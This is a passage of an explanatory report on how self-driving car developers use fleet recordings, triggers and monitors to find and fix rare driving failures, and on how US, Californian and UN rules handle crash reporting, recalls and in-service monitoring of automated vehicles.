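Waymo's engineers can replay the drives into closed lanes only because someone noticed them and the company kept the recordings. A large fleet records far more than people can watch, so its developer needs a way to pick out the few moments that matter and turn them into better driving. Developers generally do this in a loop, and a failure can drop out of the loop at any step:

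| Step | What happens | How a failure can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Software on the car saves a recording when a preset condition occurs | No condition matches the failure |
| Upload | The car sends the recording to the developer | The owner hasn't consented, or the connection is poor |
| Search | Programs and people look through the recordings | The failure ranks too low for anyone to watch |
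| Triage | Engineers sort failures by severity | The failure did no harm that time, so it looks minor |
| Labelling | People or programs record what the car should have done | The label is wrong |
| Retraining or rule change | Engineers change the software | The change fixes only the recorded case |
| Regression tests | The developer checks that nothing else has got worse | The tests leave out whatever has got worse |
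| Staged release | Part of the fleet gets the new version first | Too few cars have it to meet a rare problem |
| Monitoring | The developer compares the results with its predictions | Its measures don't cover the new failure |

Tesla, Mobileye and Waymo have each described parts of this loop. Tesla's documents give the most detail on collecting recordings, Mobileye's on finding patterns in recordings, and Waymo's on deciding what to fix and release.

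### What the cars save

Tesla collects data from cars that its customers own and supervise. Tesla's European patent *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025) explains how triggers on these cars can work. The patent describes a possible design, so Tesla's current system may differ.

Suppose Tesla's engineers want more pictures of tyres in the road. They train a small classifier, a program that scores how likely an image is to show a tyre, on perhaps a hundred to a thousand examples. The classifier uses the intermediate results of the large neural network that already runs in the car, so it needs little extra computing power. When the score passes a threshold, the car uploads the images. Reviewers remove the false hits, and Tesla trains the large network on the rest. Because the classifier does not control the car, Tesla can send it to the fleet without a new release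 of the driving software and start collecting images within minutes.

This is a quick way to collect examples of something engineers already know they need, but it misses some. In the patent's examples, a car might store 100 classifiers but run only 40 at a time, and a trigger might save at most one recording every 30 minutes to avoid duplicates. A classifier trained on a few hundred tyres may also miss one at an odd angle. In Karpathy's remedy, once several cars have reported something at the same place, the server can tell every nearby car to upload images regardless of the classifier's score. That would work for a tyre that lies on a slip road all morning, but not for a brief event such as a child running into the street.

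Privacy rules also limit the data Tesla receives. According to Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice*, a car shares video for training only if its owner has opted in, and each clip is anonymous and lasts no more than 30 seconds. Cars save video automatically only after a serious event such as a collision or an airbag deployment. These protections are reasonable, but Tesla may never see a near miss in the car of an owner who declined. Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* adds that battery power and connectivity can limit the data, and a recording may not capture the whole event.

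Tesla also has a method that doesn't require anyone to name the situation beforehand. In a letter to the California DMV, which Automotive Testing Technology International published in February 2018, the company described a "shadow mode" in which self-driving features run in the background while a person drives. Tesla can then compare what the software would have done with what the driver did. If the driver brakes when the software would have kept going, the data from that moment may be worth saving.

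In shadow mode, a disagreement between the driver and the software is not necessarily a failure, since two good drivers may pass an obstacle on different sides. Shadow mode also misses errors that the driver and the software share, such as overlooking a school bus's stop arm. Because the software doesn't control the car, shadow mode, like an open-loop test, can't show what would result from the software's choices. And a driverless taxi has no human driver to compare with, so the method stops working when a developer most needs to know what its cars are getting wrong.

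Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, claimed in a presentation that the fleet can provide 500 years of driving data every day (summarised in Merritt, 2025). That is about 4.4 million hours, which would take more than half a million people to watch in eight-hour shifts. Nearly all of it therefore has to stay in the cars, and what Tesla learns depends heavily on which data its triggers select for upload.

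### How many clips people must review

Even a good trigger produces mostly false alarms when the failure it looks for is rare. Take a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and makes a certain dangerous mistake once every million miles, or four times a week. Suppose that a trigger catches 80% of these mistakes and also raises a false alarm once every 1,000 miles. (Apart from the mileage, these figures are invented.)

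The trigger catches 3.2 real failures a week and sends in 4,000 false alarms with them. The number of clips that reviewers must watch to find one real failure is:

clips per failure = 1 + (false alarms per mile) / (detection rate × failures per mile)

= 1 + 0.001 / (0.8 × 0.000001) = 1,251

At two minutes a clip, finding one failure takes about 42 hours, roughly a working week. Changing the assumptions gives these results:

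| Case | Clips to review per week | Real failures found per week | Clips per real failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4,003 | 3.2 | 1,251 |
| Failure ten times rarer | 4,000 | 0.3 | 12,501 |
| Fleet ten times larger | 40,032 | 32 | 1,251 |
| Stricter trigger: a tenth of the false alarms, but only 40% detection | 402 | 1.6 | 251 |
| Second filter that removes 99% of false alarms and 10% of real failures | 43 | 2.9 | 15 |

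With a larger fleet, developers find more failures, but each one takes just as much work to find. A second automatic filter greatly reduces that work, so developers now use AI models to search their recordings.

The table leaves out how the developer would find the failures that the trigger misses. In the original case, the trigger misses 0.8 failures a week, or one per 5 million miles. At an average speed of 25 miles per hour, a reviewer would have to watch about 200,000 hours of randomly chosen driving to find one. Random checks can catch common mistakes that the triggers miss, but not rare ones.

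To build the nuReasoning data set, Huang and colleagues searched automatically for difficult driving. A vision-language model scored 30-second clips from Motional, a robotaxi developer, from 1 to 10 for difficulty, and human experts confirmed about 82% of the clips that scored 5 or more. That is a far higher yield than one in 1,251, but difficult driving is much more common than failure, and Motional's engineers had already filtered the logs. The model may also have scored some difficult clips below 5 because it saw only the front camera's view, and the 82% doesn't measure how many.

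nuReasoning counts an unusual thing only if the car reacts to it. That rule suits a data set about driving decisions, but it would work badly for finding failures. A car that doesn't detect a hazard won't react to it, so the rule would exclude some of the worst failures.

Other searches score the danger in a scene regardless of how the car reacted. In *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict risk from vehicle movements. Given one hazardous and one ordinary scene, each picked at random, it ranked the hazardous one higher about 79% of the time. This ranking is useful for deciding which scenes to watch first, but if only one scene in several thousand is hazardous, many ordinary scenes will still rank above it.

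### From one failure to a class of failures

Once engineers find a failure, they need to know whether it was a fluke, and they need more examples of it. In May 2026, Mobileye announced Meteor, a tool it built for this. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes Meteor's purpose as separating the discovery of failures from their repair.

Meteor is an AI agent that searches millions of hours of recorded driving. A vision-language model has already described each clip in about 120 words and scored it for rarity, visibility and complexity, so the agent can search in ordinary language. Meteor starts from a mistake by the driving software and proposes an explanation. In one example, the software seemed to give too little weight to a person unless the head, torso and legs were all visible. The agent then searched for similar cases with phrases such as "Torso visible, no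 legs" and "Feet hidden by car hood".

Next, the agent runs the driving software on the new examples. If the software does much worse on them than on average, it accepts the explanation and passes the examples on for training. If there are too few real examples, a second tool, Genario, generates artificial ones with varied light and weather, according to Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026).

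The training itself also has a different aim. Ordinary training reduces the average error over all driving, so a situation with probability p contributes at most about p to the total, even if the software fails in it every time. Mobileye's version is:

minimise over θ, maximise over s: average error of θ on variations of s

Here θ stands for the software's adjustable settings and s for a situation that the agent can describe, such as a motorcycle rider lying in the road. The agent looks for the situation in which the software does worst, and training concentrates on that situation, however rare. Averaging over many variations keeps a single mislabelled image from dominating the training, as it can in older methods that concentrate on individual errors.

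This is a sensible answer to the problem that networks learn little from isolated rare examples, but it deliberately leaves some rare events unaddressed. Mobileye says that Meteor isn't meant to target "black swan" events, its term for combinations of conditions that will essentially never recur. In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's framework, an error counts as reproducible only if the agent can name it, so a weakness with no simple description, such as a bad response to a particular arrangement of five vehicles, may not count. The agent also starts with errors on the training set, which are judged against existing labels, so it can't easily find errors that the labels share.

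Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conclude that the tail is "enumerable once you have the right semantic tools". If so, the rare situations in driving are closer to a short list than Koopman fears, because one round of training would cover a whole class of them. But Mobileye has published examples, not measured results. It would help to know how many classes Meteor has found, how far the error rate in each one fell on new recordings, and whether the software got worse at anything else.

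Labels are another weak point, because developers increasingly let AI models write them. For nuReasoning, a model labelled what the car should do and whether the alternatives would have been safe. Human reviewers agreed with about 85% of its labels for driving decisions and 76% for alternatives. They corrected the rest or left out unclear cases, but a developer that labels millions of clips can't check every one by hand. If a quarter of the labels for alternatives were wrong, the software could learn the wrong lesson from a correctly identified failure.

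### Deciding what to fix and release

Mobileye's process sorts failures by whether they recur, while Waymo's sorts them by how much harm they could do. If a car does something extraordinary once and nearly kills a person, Mobileye's process may discard the event because it can't find another like it, but Waymo's should treat it as urgent.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve criteria that Waymo uses to approve a release. Under one of them, staff rate each software fault by the worst harm it could plausibly have caused rather than the harm it did cause. This is the right approach, because a fault that did no harm on an empty street could have injured a child had one been there. Under another, any risk that remains above "very low" after engineers have tried to reduce it becomes an escalated issue with a deadline. A separate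 field-safety programme monitors the cars in service for new risks and can suspend part or all of the service. Favarò and colleagues say that a single event has previously been enough to block a release or restrict one already on the road.

The repair may be a new rule, a restriction on where the cars drive, or more training. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a training loop in which an AI model called the Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's recordings. Waymo generates better ways of handling the same moments and uses them as training data. The company then tests the retrained software in simulation, where the Critic checks the fixes, and puts it through a safety review.

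An approved release goes out in stages, by city and by share of the fleet, with extra monitoring at the start. Waymo's Safety Board can also cap the number of miles. These limits reduce the damage a bad release can do, but they also reduce the chance of detecting it. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and a tenth of it runs the new version, that version covers 400,000 miles in a week. A new fault that appears once every million miles would have a 33% chance of showing up in that time. The school-bus regression of 2025 had reached most of the fleet before the first event that Waymo traced to it occurred.

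Another of the twelve criteria covers situations with a high potential for injury. Reviewers consider, among other things, how quickly the company is still discovering new kinds of these situations. That rate is a good measure of progress against a heavy tail, but Favarò and colleagues give no figures for it and omit all of Waymo's numerical targets. They argue that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure.

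Outsiders can see that the documented process is well designed, but they must judge its results from incidents. Those results are mixed. In the closed-lane cases, Waymo reviewed groups of failures quickly but took longer to review the first individual failure.

### Errors that the car doesn't notice

A trigger for tyres finds only tyres, while broader triggers, such as hard braking or a request for remote help, can catch situations nobody has listed. But the broader triggers miss cases where the car is confidently wrong, because it doesn't brake or ask for help. Larger models won't necessarily solve this. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo executive said that even the best AI models "still hallucinate", meaning that they produce false output as if it were true.

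One remedy is to have a separate system judge the car's driving. Waymo's Critic reviews the millions of miles its cars drive each week, whether or not a car reported a problem. Waymo warns that without a good Critic, the driving software would risk "grading its own homework". But the company built the Critic, the simulator and the driving software on the same underlying model, so they may all miss the same errors. If that model has never learned that a certain light pattern means a school bus is loading, the car may drive past and the Critic may not flag it. Koopman raised a similar objection to training on artificial data in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026): "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Waymo responded by citing its crash record, which is good evidence of average safety but not of whether the systems miss the same errors.

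Hindsight may give the Critic an advantage over the car. An object that was a blur at 200 feet is usually clear at 20, so a program with the whole recording can work out what the car should have recognised earlier. Hindsight doesn't help if the object stays ambiguous or if the model has learned the rule incorrectly. Some of the evidence then has to come from outside the system, from passengers, police or cameras on school buses. Waymo says it uses feedback from riders and communities to find problems.

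Another approach is to add a monitor that warns of trouble while the car is driving. Some monitors look for unfamiliar images. One method trains a network to reconstruct ordinary camera images and treats a large reconstruction error as a warning, on the assumption that the network will do badly with anything unlike them. Such a monitor could raise an alarm at a strange but harmless mural beside the road, and it might miss a danger that looks familiar, such as a car braking suddenly.

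Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, instead trained a monitor on the internal signals of a driving system, including the objects it detects, the movements it predicts and the path it plans. The monitor estimates whether the car will crash within three seconds. They tested it with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, in simulations of vehicles cutting in on a highway and of the car crossing a junction through traffic.

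Cheng and colleagues then had the monitor's mistakes guide a search for its own blind spots. A program varied the simulated situations, concentrated on those in which the monitor had missed a crash or raised a false alarm, and retrained it on the results. The table gives the share of dangerous moments, those within three seconds of a crash, that each monitor detected when its makers allowed false alarms in 5% or 1% of safe moments:

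| Monitor | Highway, 5% | Highway, 1% | Junction, 5% | Junction, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision, from speeds and distances | 23% | 0% | 22% | 2% |
| Image reconstruction | 31% | 8% | 53% | 24% |
| Internal signals | 47% | 18% | 76% | 54% |
| Internal signals, after the search for blind spots | 54% | 22% | 78% | 56% |

The internal signals clearly helped, and the monitor warned of crashes more than two seconds ahead on average. The search for blind spots added less overall but helped substantially in the hardest cases. Among highway crashes that the original monitor had missed, it raised detection of dangerous moments from 25% to 40% at the looser setting, while retraining on randomly chosen situations raised it only to 29%.

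These monitors are still far from dependable. Even the best one missed nearly half of the dangerous moments on the highway, and at the 5% setting it would raise false alarms for about three minutes in every hour of safe driving. That might be acceptable for deciding which recordings to save, but not for applying the brakes. On real roads, almost every alarm would be false, because crashes are far rarer there than in the simulation, where a quarter of the highway runs ended in one.

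The search could also find blind spots only within the two situations that Cheng and colleagues had set up. It varied 20 settings on the highway and 10 at the junction, such as the other vehicles' speeds and starting times. A monitor can become much better at recognising dangerous cut-ins this way without getting any better at recognising floods.

### Whether a larger fleet solves the problem

Tesla argued in its 2018 letter that billions of miles from customers' cars let it develop its system more efficiently than a small test fleet would. The argument has considerable merit, because a larger fleet encounters rare situations sooner and collects more examples of them for training. A situation that occurs once in 100 million miles will turn up about every 25 weeks in a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, but every two or three weeks in a fleet ten times that size.

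Mobileye, which says it receives daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles, has concluded that more data is "necessary, but not sufficient". Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate that if error falls as slowly with added data as it does in many large AI models, cutting it by a factor of 10,000 could take 10^40 times as much data. That extrapolation is too long to take literally. Mobileye is also promoting its own alternative, although a company with that much data has little reason to play down its value.

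There are few public measurements of what a large fleet achieves, but one exists for an older version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. Tesla had said that version 13 would drive five to six times as far as version 12.5 between necessary interventions by the driver. Electrek compared records collected by volunteers and found an average of 489 miles for version 13 and 183 for version 12.5, or about 2.7 times as far. The comparison is rough because volunteers choose their own roads and decide for themselves when an intervention is necessary. It suggests that the software was improving quickly, though less quickly than Tesla had claimed. Because events that happen every few hundred miles aren't rare, the comparison is of little use for judging how the software handles rare situations.

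Failures that returned after a fix are stronger evidence against relying on fleet size. Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after a software update and a special data-collection session in Austin, and they entered closed lanes again after two rounds of corrections. The company already had recordings of both failures, so a larger fleet would mainly have given it more of the same. It lacked a fix that also worked for the next bus or the next arrangement of cones.

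A larger fleet probably helps most with failures that nobody has seen yet, and much less with failures that engineers have seen but not managed to fix. Developers could show which kind limits their progress more by publishing how often their fleets find a new class of failure and how often an old class returns after a fix. Tesla, Mobileye and Waymo give neither figure in their accounts of how they learn from their fleets.

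## US crash reports, recalls and state permits

Regulators can require companies to disclose some of the data their fleets record. In the United States, they mostly do this after the cars are in service, because no federal agency approves driving systems beforehand. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors but not how well the software drives.

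Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit query the same day to examine how Tesla had certified the car, including its decisions that some standards did not apply (NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026)). States can be stricter, and California requires a permit for driverless cars on its roads.

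### What companies must report

Before 2021, NHTSA learned of crashes involving automated driving late and inconsistently. It then issued the Standing General Order, which now requires 106 named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. The order covers both automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance, in which a human must keep watching the road. A crash counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so a system switching itself off just before impact doesn't exempt the company from reporting.

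| What happened | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
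| Only property damage, $1,000 or less | Report by the 15th of the next month if the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | No report |

NHTSA defines a crash broadly. If a robotaxi brakes for no reason and two cars behind it collide, the operator may have to report the crash even though nothing touched the robotaxi. The reporting deadline is counted from when the company receives notice, which can be a news story or a customer's unverified complaint. Penalties can reach $27,874 a day for each violation, so a report filed a month late could cost about $836,000.

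The public gets a monthly data file with the company's name, the month, the type of road and usually a short description of the crash. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies may ask to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation system, whether the car was inside its ODD, and the description. Without the version, outsiders can't look for a regression by checking whether crashes increased after a particular software release.

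NHTSA eased the order in 2025, as Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes, after speculation early that year that the new administration would scrap it. The amendment, which took effect on 16 June 2025, dropped a one-day deadline for some crashes, introduced the $1,000 threshold and ended the monthly reports in which companies said they had nothing to report. It also removed many minor cases in which another driver had bumped into a stationary robotaxi. That is sensible, but the number of reports before and after June 2025 should not be compared without adjusting for the change.

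In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged and asked the White House budget office to approve another three years of data collection. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), it explained its decision and replied to critics who wanted more reporting and companies that wanted less. The order is currently set to expire in April 2028, but the agency plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

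### How a collision in Santa Monica reached investigators

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car had just dropped off a passenger and was empty. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) draws on video from the car and a school surveillance camera. The girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a stop sign, then crossed quickly between that vehicle and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo car, coming the other way at 17 mph, braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb. A remote assistant in Michigan called 911.

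Waymo told NHTSA about the collision that day. On 28 January, the last day allowed, it filed the report that the order required, and NHTSA opened an investigation the same day (NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026)). The girl had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. The five-day deadline applied because the car had hit a pedestrian, however lightly.

Early accounts can change. NHTSA wrote in its opening summary that the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB later described the vehicles as waiting in a queue. The difference could matter because a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time is a fairly clear warning that a child may step out.

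Waymo said its system detected the girl as soon as she emerged, according to KFI AM 640's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near School, NHTSA Launches Investigation* (2026). If so, the main question is whether the car should have been going more slowly. With hard braking and no delay, a car needs about 14 feet to stop from 17 mph and 5 feet from 10 mph. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. NHTSA is examining whether the car showed appropriate caution, how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools, and what the car did after the impact.

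Neither investigation seems to have produced an outcome yet. The NTSB was still working on the probable cause in March, and Claims Journal mentioned NHTSA's investigation in November without reporting a result. Even so, the order served its first purpose well, since a federal investigation of the whole fleet's behaviour around schools began five days after a minor injury.

### What a recall means when the company owns the cars

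NHTSA usually begins with a preliminary evaluation like the one in Santa Monica. If the evidence justifies it, the agency moves to a more detailed engineering analysis and may press the company for a recall. Companies often recall their vehicles before it gets that far.

Investigators can demand far more than a crash report contains. In its December 2025 letter about school buses, NHTSA asked Waymo for video starting at least 30 seconds before each possible violation, including video of any remote assistance. It also asked for reconstructions showing the path the car had planned and the movements it had predicted for other road users, and a list of every relevant software change since March 2020. With that material, an investigator could probably tell whether a car failed to detect a stop arm or detected it and drove on.

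An investigation can end without a ruling on whether the cars are safe. NHTSA opened one in May 2024 after 22 reports of Waymo cars colliding with things or behaving unexpectedly, and closed it 14 months later without further action. The agency cited its analysis of the data and two recalls by Waymo, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025).

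When an ordinary car is recalled, the manufacturer writes to the owners, who have to bring the car in for repair. Some never do, so federal procedure tracks the repairs for years. Waymo has to file eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones for its June 2026 recall over freeway construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

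Recall completion figures are much less useful when a company owns every affected car and can update them all remotely. Waymo can reach 100% completion within weeks, and it had updated every affected car before it filed the school bus recall. The figures show that every car has the new software, but not whether it works. To find that out, NHTSA has to open a recall query, as it did over the school buses in November 2026.

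A recall can also come before the repair. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) describes a recall filed without a final fix, with the cars staying off freeways in the meantime. For a fleet like Waymo's, a recall is mostly a public record, and it's valuable because the company has to describe the defect, how it found out and what it will do. Most of what outsiders know about why Waymo's cars passed school buses or drove into floods comes from these filings.

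### What Cruise left out

Crash reports, recalls and state permits all depend on companies telling the truth. When a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, the company's written reports to NHTSA described the initial collision but left out the dragging. Someone who read only those reports would have thought that a human driver knocked a person into the path of a robotaxi, which then stopped.

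Cruise staff also met California officials and played video of the crash. The DMV said it had not seen the dragging in that meeting and had learned of it from another government agency. Cruise maintained it had shown the full video. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to review the affair later found that its staff had meant to rely on the video to show what happened, that a bad internet connection had probably interfered, and that nobody had pointed out the dragging.

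The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The financial penalties came later and were small for a company on which General Motors had spent billions:

| Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million |
| US Justice Department | $500,000, with an admission that Cruise had filed a false report |

As intended, the order led to a prompt report of a serious crash. But regulators could not have detected the omission from the reporting form alone, and they relied on other evidence to find it. In 2026, some commenters asked NHTSA to require independent verification of reports. NHTSA refused, arguing that verification would delay information it wants while the evidence is fresh, and that it already compares reports with police records, news stories and complaints.

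That is a good reason not to hold up the first report, but a weaker one for not asking for the video soon afterwards. Robotaxis record their surroundings anyway, and Cruise's omission would have been much harder if operators had been required to submit the full recording of any crash involving a pedestrian, up to the point where the car finally stops.

### California's permits

The suspension hurt Cruise more than the fines did. California requires one permit from the DMV to run driverless cars and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. Either agency can stop a service by withdrawing its permit, an option NHTSA lacks because it issues no equivalent permit.

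The DMV can also impose narrower restrictions, such as a limit on fleet size or the freeway ban it applied to Waymo in November 2026. These are probably more useful than the power to shut a company down, because a regulator whose only option is to take hundreds of cars off the road will tend to wait until something terrible happens. With narrower restrictions, it can limit driving on one type of road after a few near misses.

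Police normally ticket the driver for a moving violation, but a driverless car has no driver. A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets an officer issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the DMV. This gives the DMV a record, from outside the company, of bad driving that didn't end in a crash. However, the notices depend on an officer being there, whereas cameras recorded most of the known school-bus violations in Austin.

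California's reporting rules also go further than the federal order. Companies that carry passengers regularly file trip data, including mileage, with the Public Utilities Commission, and the DMV's 2026 rules extend reporting to events such as cars becoming immobilized in traffic. These rules don't cover incidents in other states, such as Waymo's cars driving into floods in Texas and past stopped school buses in Georgia.

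### Dangerous driving that ends without a crash

Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes at least 24 times in 2026 and hit nothing, so the federal order required no reports. It also requires no report when a car passes a school bus while children are crossing, or delays an ambulance, if no crash results. NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation after a media report, when it had no crashes or injuries on file.

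Crash reports can be slow to reveal dangerous driving that rarely causes a crash. If one in 1,000 illegal passes of a school bus ended with a car hitting a child, a fleet would make, on average, 1,000 such passes before a child was hurt and the order required a report.

NHTSA also learns of problems from complaints and news stories. In July 2026 its head told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). The agency points out that a manufacturer must report a safety defect whether or not anyone has crashed, but that duty depends on somebody first deciding that the behaviour is a defect. Waymo filed its school-bus recall 79 days after the first event that it traced to the faulty release, whereas it would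 have had five days to report a crash that injured a pedestrian.

NHTSA objects to near-miss reports because of the extra work, and for a broad definition of "near miss" it is right. If a fleet driving 4 million miles a week braked hard once every 1,000 miles, it would have 4,000 events a week to report. At NHTSA's estimate of two hours per report, that would take 8,000 hours of work a week, nearly all of it on harmless events.

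Reporting only a short list of serious violations would take much less time. The list could include passing a stopped school bus, entering a closed road and blocking an emergency vehicle, all of which fleets have already done repeatedly. At two hours each, reports on Waymo's 24 known entries into closed lanes would have taken 48 hours. The list would miss any kind of failure that nobody had thought to include, so NHTSA would still need complaints and bystanders' videos.

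### Counts without miles

Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many cars they run or how far they drive. Suppose one company reports 100 crashes in 50 million miles and another reports 10 in 1 million. The first company crashes a fifth as often per mile, but it looks ten times worse in the public data.

The counts are also a poor guide to fault. In July 2026 a human driver in Miami Beach made a U-turn and hit a cyclist, whose bicycle slid into a Waymo car that had already stopped. The cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries, so Waymo had to report the crash within five days. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces the report, and the description makes the sequence clear, but anyone counting serious injuries in the data file would add this one to Waymo's total.

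Several commenters wanted NHTSA to collect mileage. The agency replied that the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates. This is partly convincing, since NHTSA doesn't need a crash rate to spot a serious failure, such as a car dragging someone along the street. But mileage would also improve the early warning. If a company's reports rise from 20 a month to 40, NHTSA needs to know whether the company's cars are driving worse or just driving twice as far.

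### The industry's objections to wider reporting

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most large carmakers, opposes keeping the order in its current form. In its comments to NHTSA, it says that the agency has underestimated the work involved and has never tried to show that the safety benefit justifies that work.

NHTSA puts the total at 19,208 hours a year, equivalent to about ten full-time employees across the industry. The Alliance answers that this counts only the reports companies file, and that they also have to check whether every crash they hear about qualifies. It says manufacturers sent NHTSA about 18,000 injury, death and property damage claims and notices a year between 2018 and 2022 under a separate programme. If checking each one took an hour, that would add about nine full-time employees. The real workload may be higher, because first reports are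 often vague and companies have to keep checking for new information, but it would have to be many times higher to seriously burden an industry of this size.

The argument about burden also applies mainly to driver assistance. About half of new cars in the 2025 model year offered a Level 2 system, and most of those cars belong to private owners, so the manufacturer may struggle to find out what happened in a crash. A robotaxi operator owns its cars and receives their data. NHTSA expects robotaxi operators to monitor all their crashes anyway.

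The Alliance makes a better argument about minor collisions, which can easily cause more than $1,000 in damage to a self-driving car and require a report because sensors are expensive. The Alliance also wants to shorten the 30-second window before a crash to five seconds, to match an international rule on driver assistance. NHTSA prefers 30 seconds because drivers may be taking over, or may be confused about whether the system is on, well before the impact.

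The Alliance complains that the crash data is of limited use and invites misleading comparisons because it lacks mileage. It is right, but its list of recommended changes doesn't include adding mileage. Waymo already publishes its driverless miles, and one monthly mileage figure from each operator would surely take less work than a single crash report.

Confidentiality is harder to judge from outside, because the public cannot see what the companies have removed. Consumer Reports (2026), the product-testing organisation, accepts that some technical details may be trade secrets but argues that the account of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. Publishing such accounts seems workable, since the public version of the Miami Beach report omits the day and the street names but still lets a reader follow what happened.

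Consumer Reports also objects that a company has to report only the crashes it has notice of. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio involving its BlueCruise driver assistance two weeks after it happened, from a social media post. It learned of another, in Philadelphia, a month after the crash, when the NTSB called. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed the data collection to send crash data. Consumer Reports wants any company with the technical means to detect crashes to be required to do so.

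NHTSA replied that "notice" already includes information from any source. That doesn't really answer the objection, which is about crashes that a company could have discovered but didn't. The gap matters less for robotaxis today than it would if people began to buy their own self-driving cars.

The Alliance would support a national data system if it replaced state and local reporting. NHTSA also wants to avoid what it calls an "onerous patchwork" of state rules. A single system would save companies some work and give researchers the same data for every city. But if it collected only what the federal order requires now, regulators would lose the data on mileage, stuck cars and police notices that California asks for.

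### Planned federal rules

Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the US administration was developing safety requirements for the behaviour of autonomous vehicles. Under one plan, listed in the regulatory agenda published by the Office of Management and Budget, NHTSA would identify driving skills that it can assess with objective, repeatable tests, and choose measures to predict and track safety outcomes. It would begin by asking for public comment, so binding requirements are probably some way off.

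NHTSA has dropped AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme in which companies would have accepted closer federal review, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in Congress, would require developers to prepare a safety case.

NHTSA has to specify a repeatable test in advance, so companies can prepare for it, and the test misses any rare situation that the agency hasn't thought of. A safety case can explain how a company looks for such situations, but agency staff would need the time and expertise to judge the explanation.

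## UN, European and British rules on in-service monitoring

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Europe, Japan and many other countries use type approval, in which a government authority examines a new model and the manufacturer may then sell identical vehicles without asking again. Type approval suits driving systems less well than parts such as headlamps, which hardly change after the test. A driving system's software keeps changing, and vehicles keep encountering situations that nobody tested. Newer rules therefore require the manufacturer, as a condition of approval, to keep checking how the system behaves on the road and report what it finds.

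### The UN's assessment method

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts a forum that writes vehicle rules used in Europe and many other countries. The forum's New Assessment/Test Method combines five kinds of evidence, or pillars. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) lists them as simulation, track tests, tests on public roads, an audit of the manufacturer's procedures, and in-service monitoring and reporting.

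The method needs its last pillar, in-service monitoring, because a car may meet a "virtually infinite" number of scenarios in its lifetime. Monitoring should give an early sign that a car is responding differently from the system the authority approved, perhaps after an update. It should also reveal scenarios missing from the tests and let other developers learn from failures.

Op den Camp and de Gelder show how road data can feed back into an estimate of the total risk:

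risk = sum over all scenarios of (how often it occurs × chance of a crash × harm per crash)

Monitoring can correct the developer's guess at how often a scenario occurs. If cars meet a police officer directing traffic five times as often as the developer assumed, the risk from that scenario is five times larger than the developer calculated, even though the software hasn't changed.

Regulators are introducing these rules before the techniques for carrying them out are ready. Op den Camp and de Gelder note that the UN working party provides no tools for applying its method, and that European research projects have mainly studied the three kinds of testing. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (April 2026) described the assessment of cars in use as "conceptual, not yet operational". The EU-funded project CERTAIN is developing methods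 for this assessment, but it runs until 2028.

### The UN regulation in late 2026

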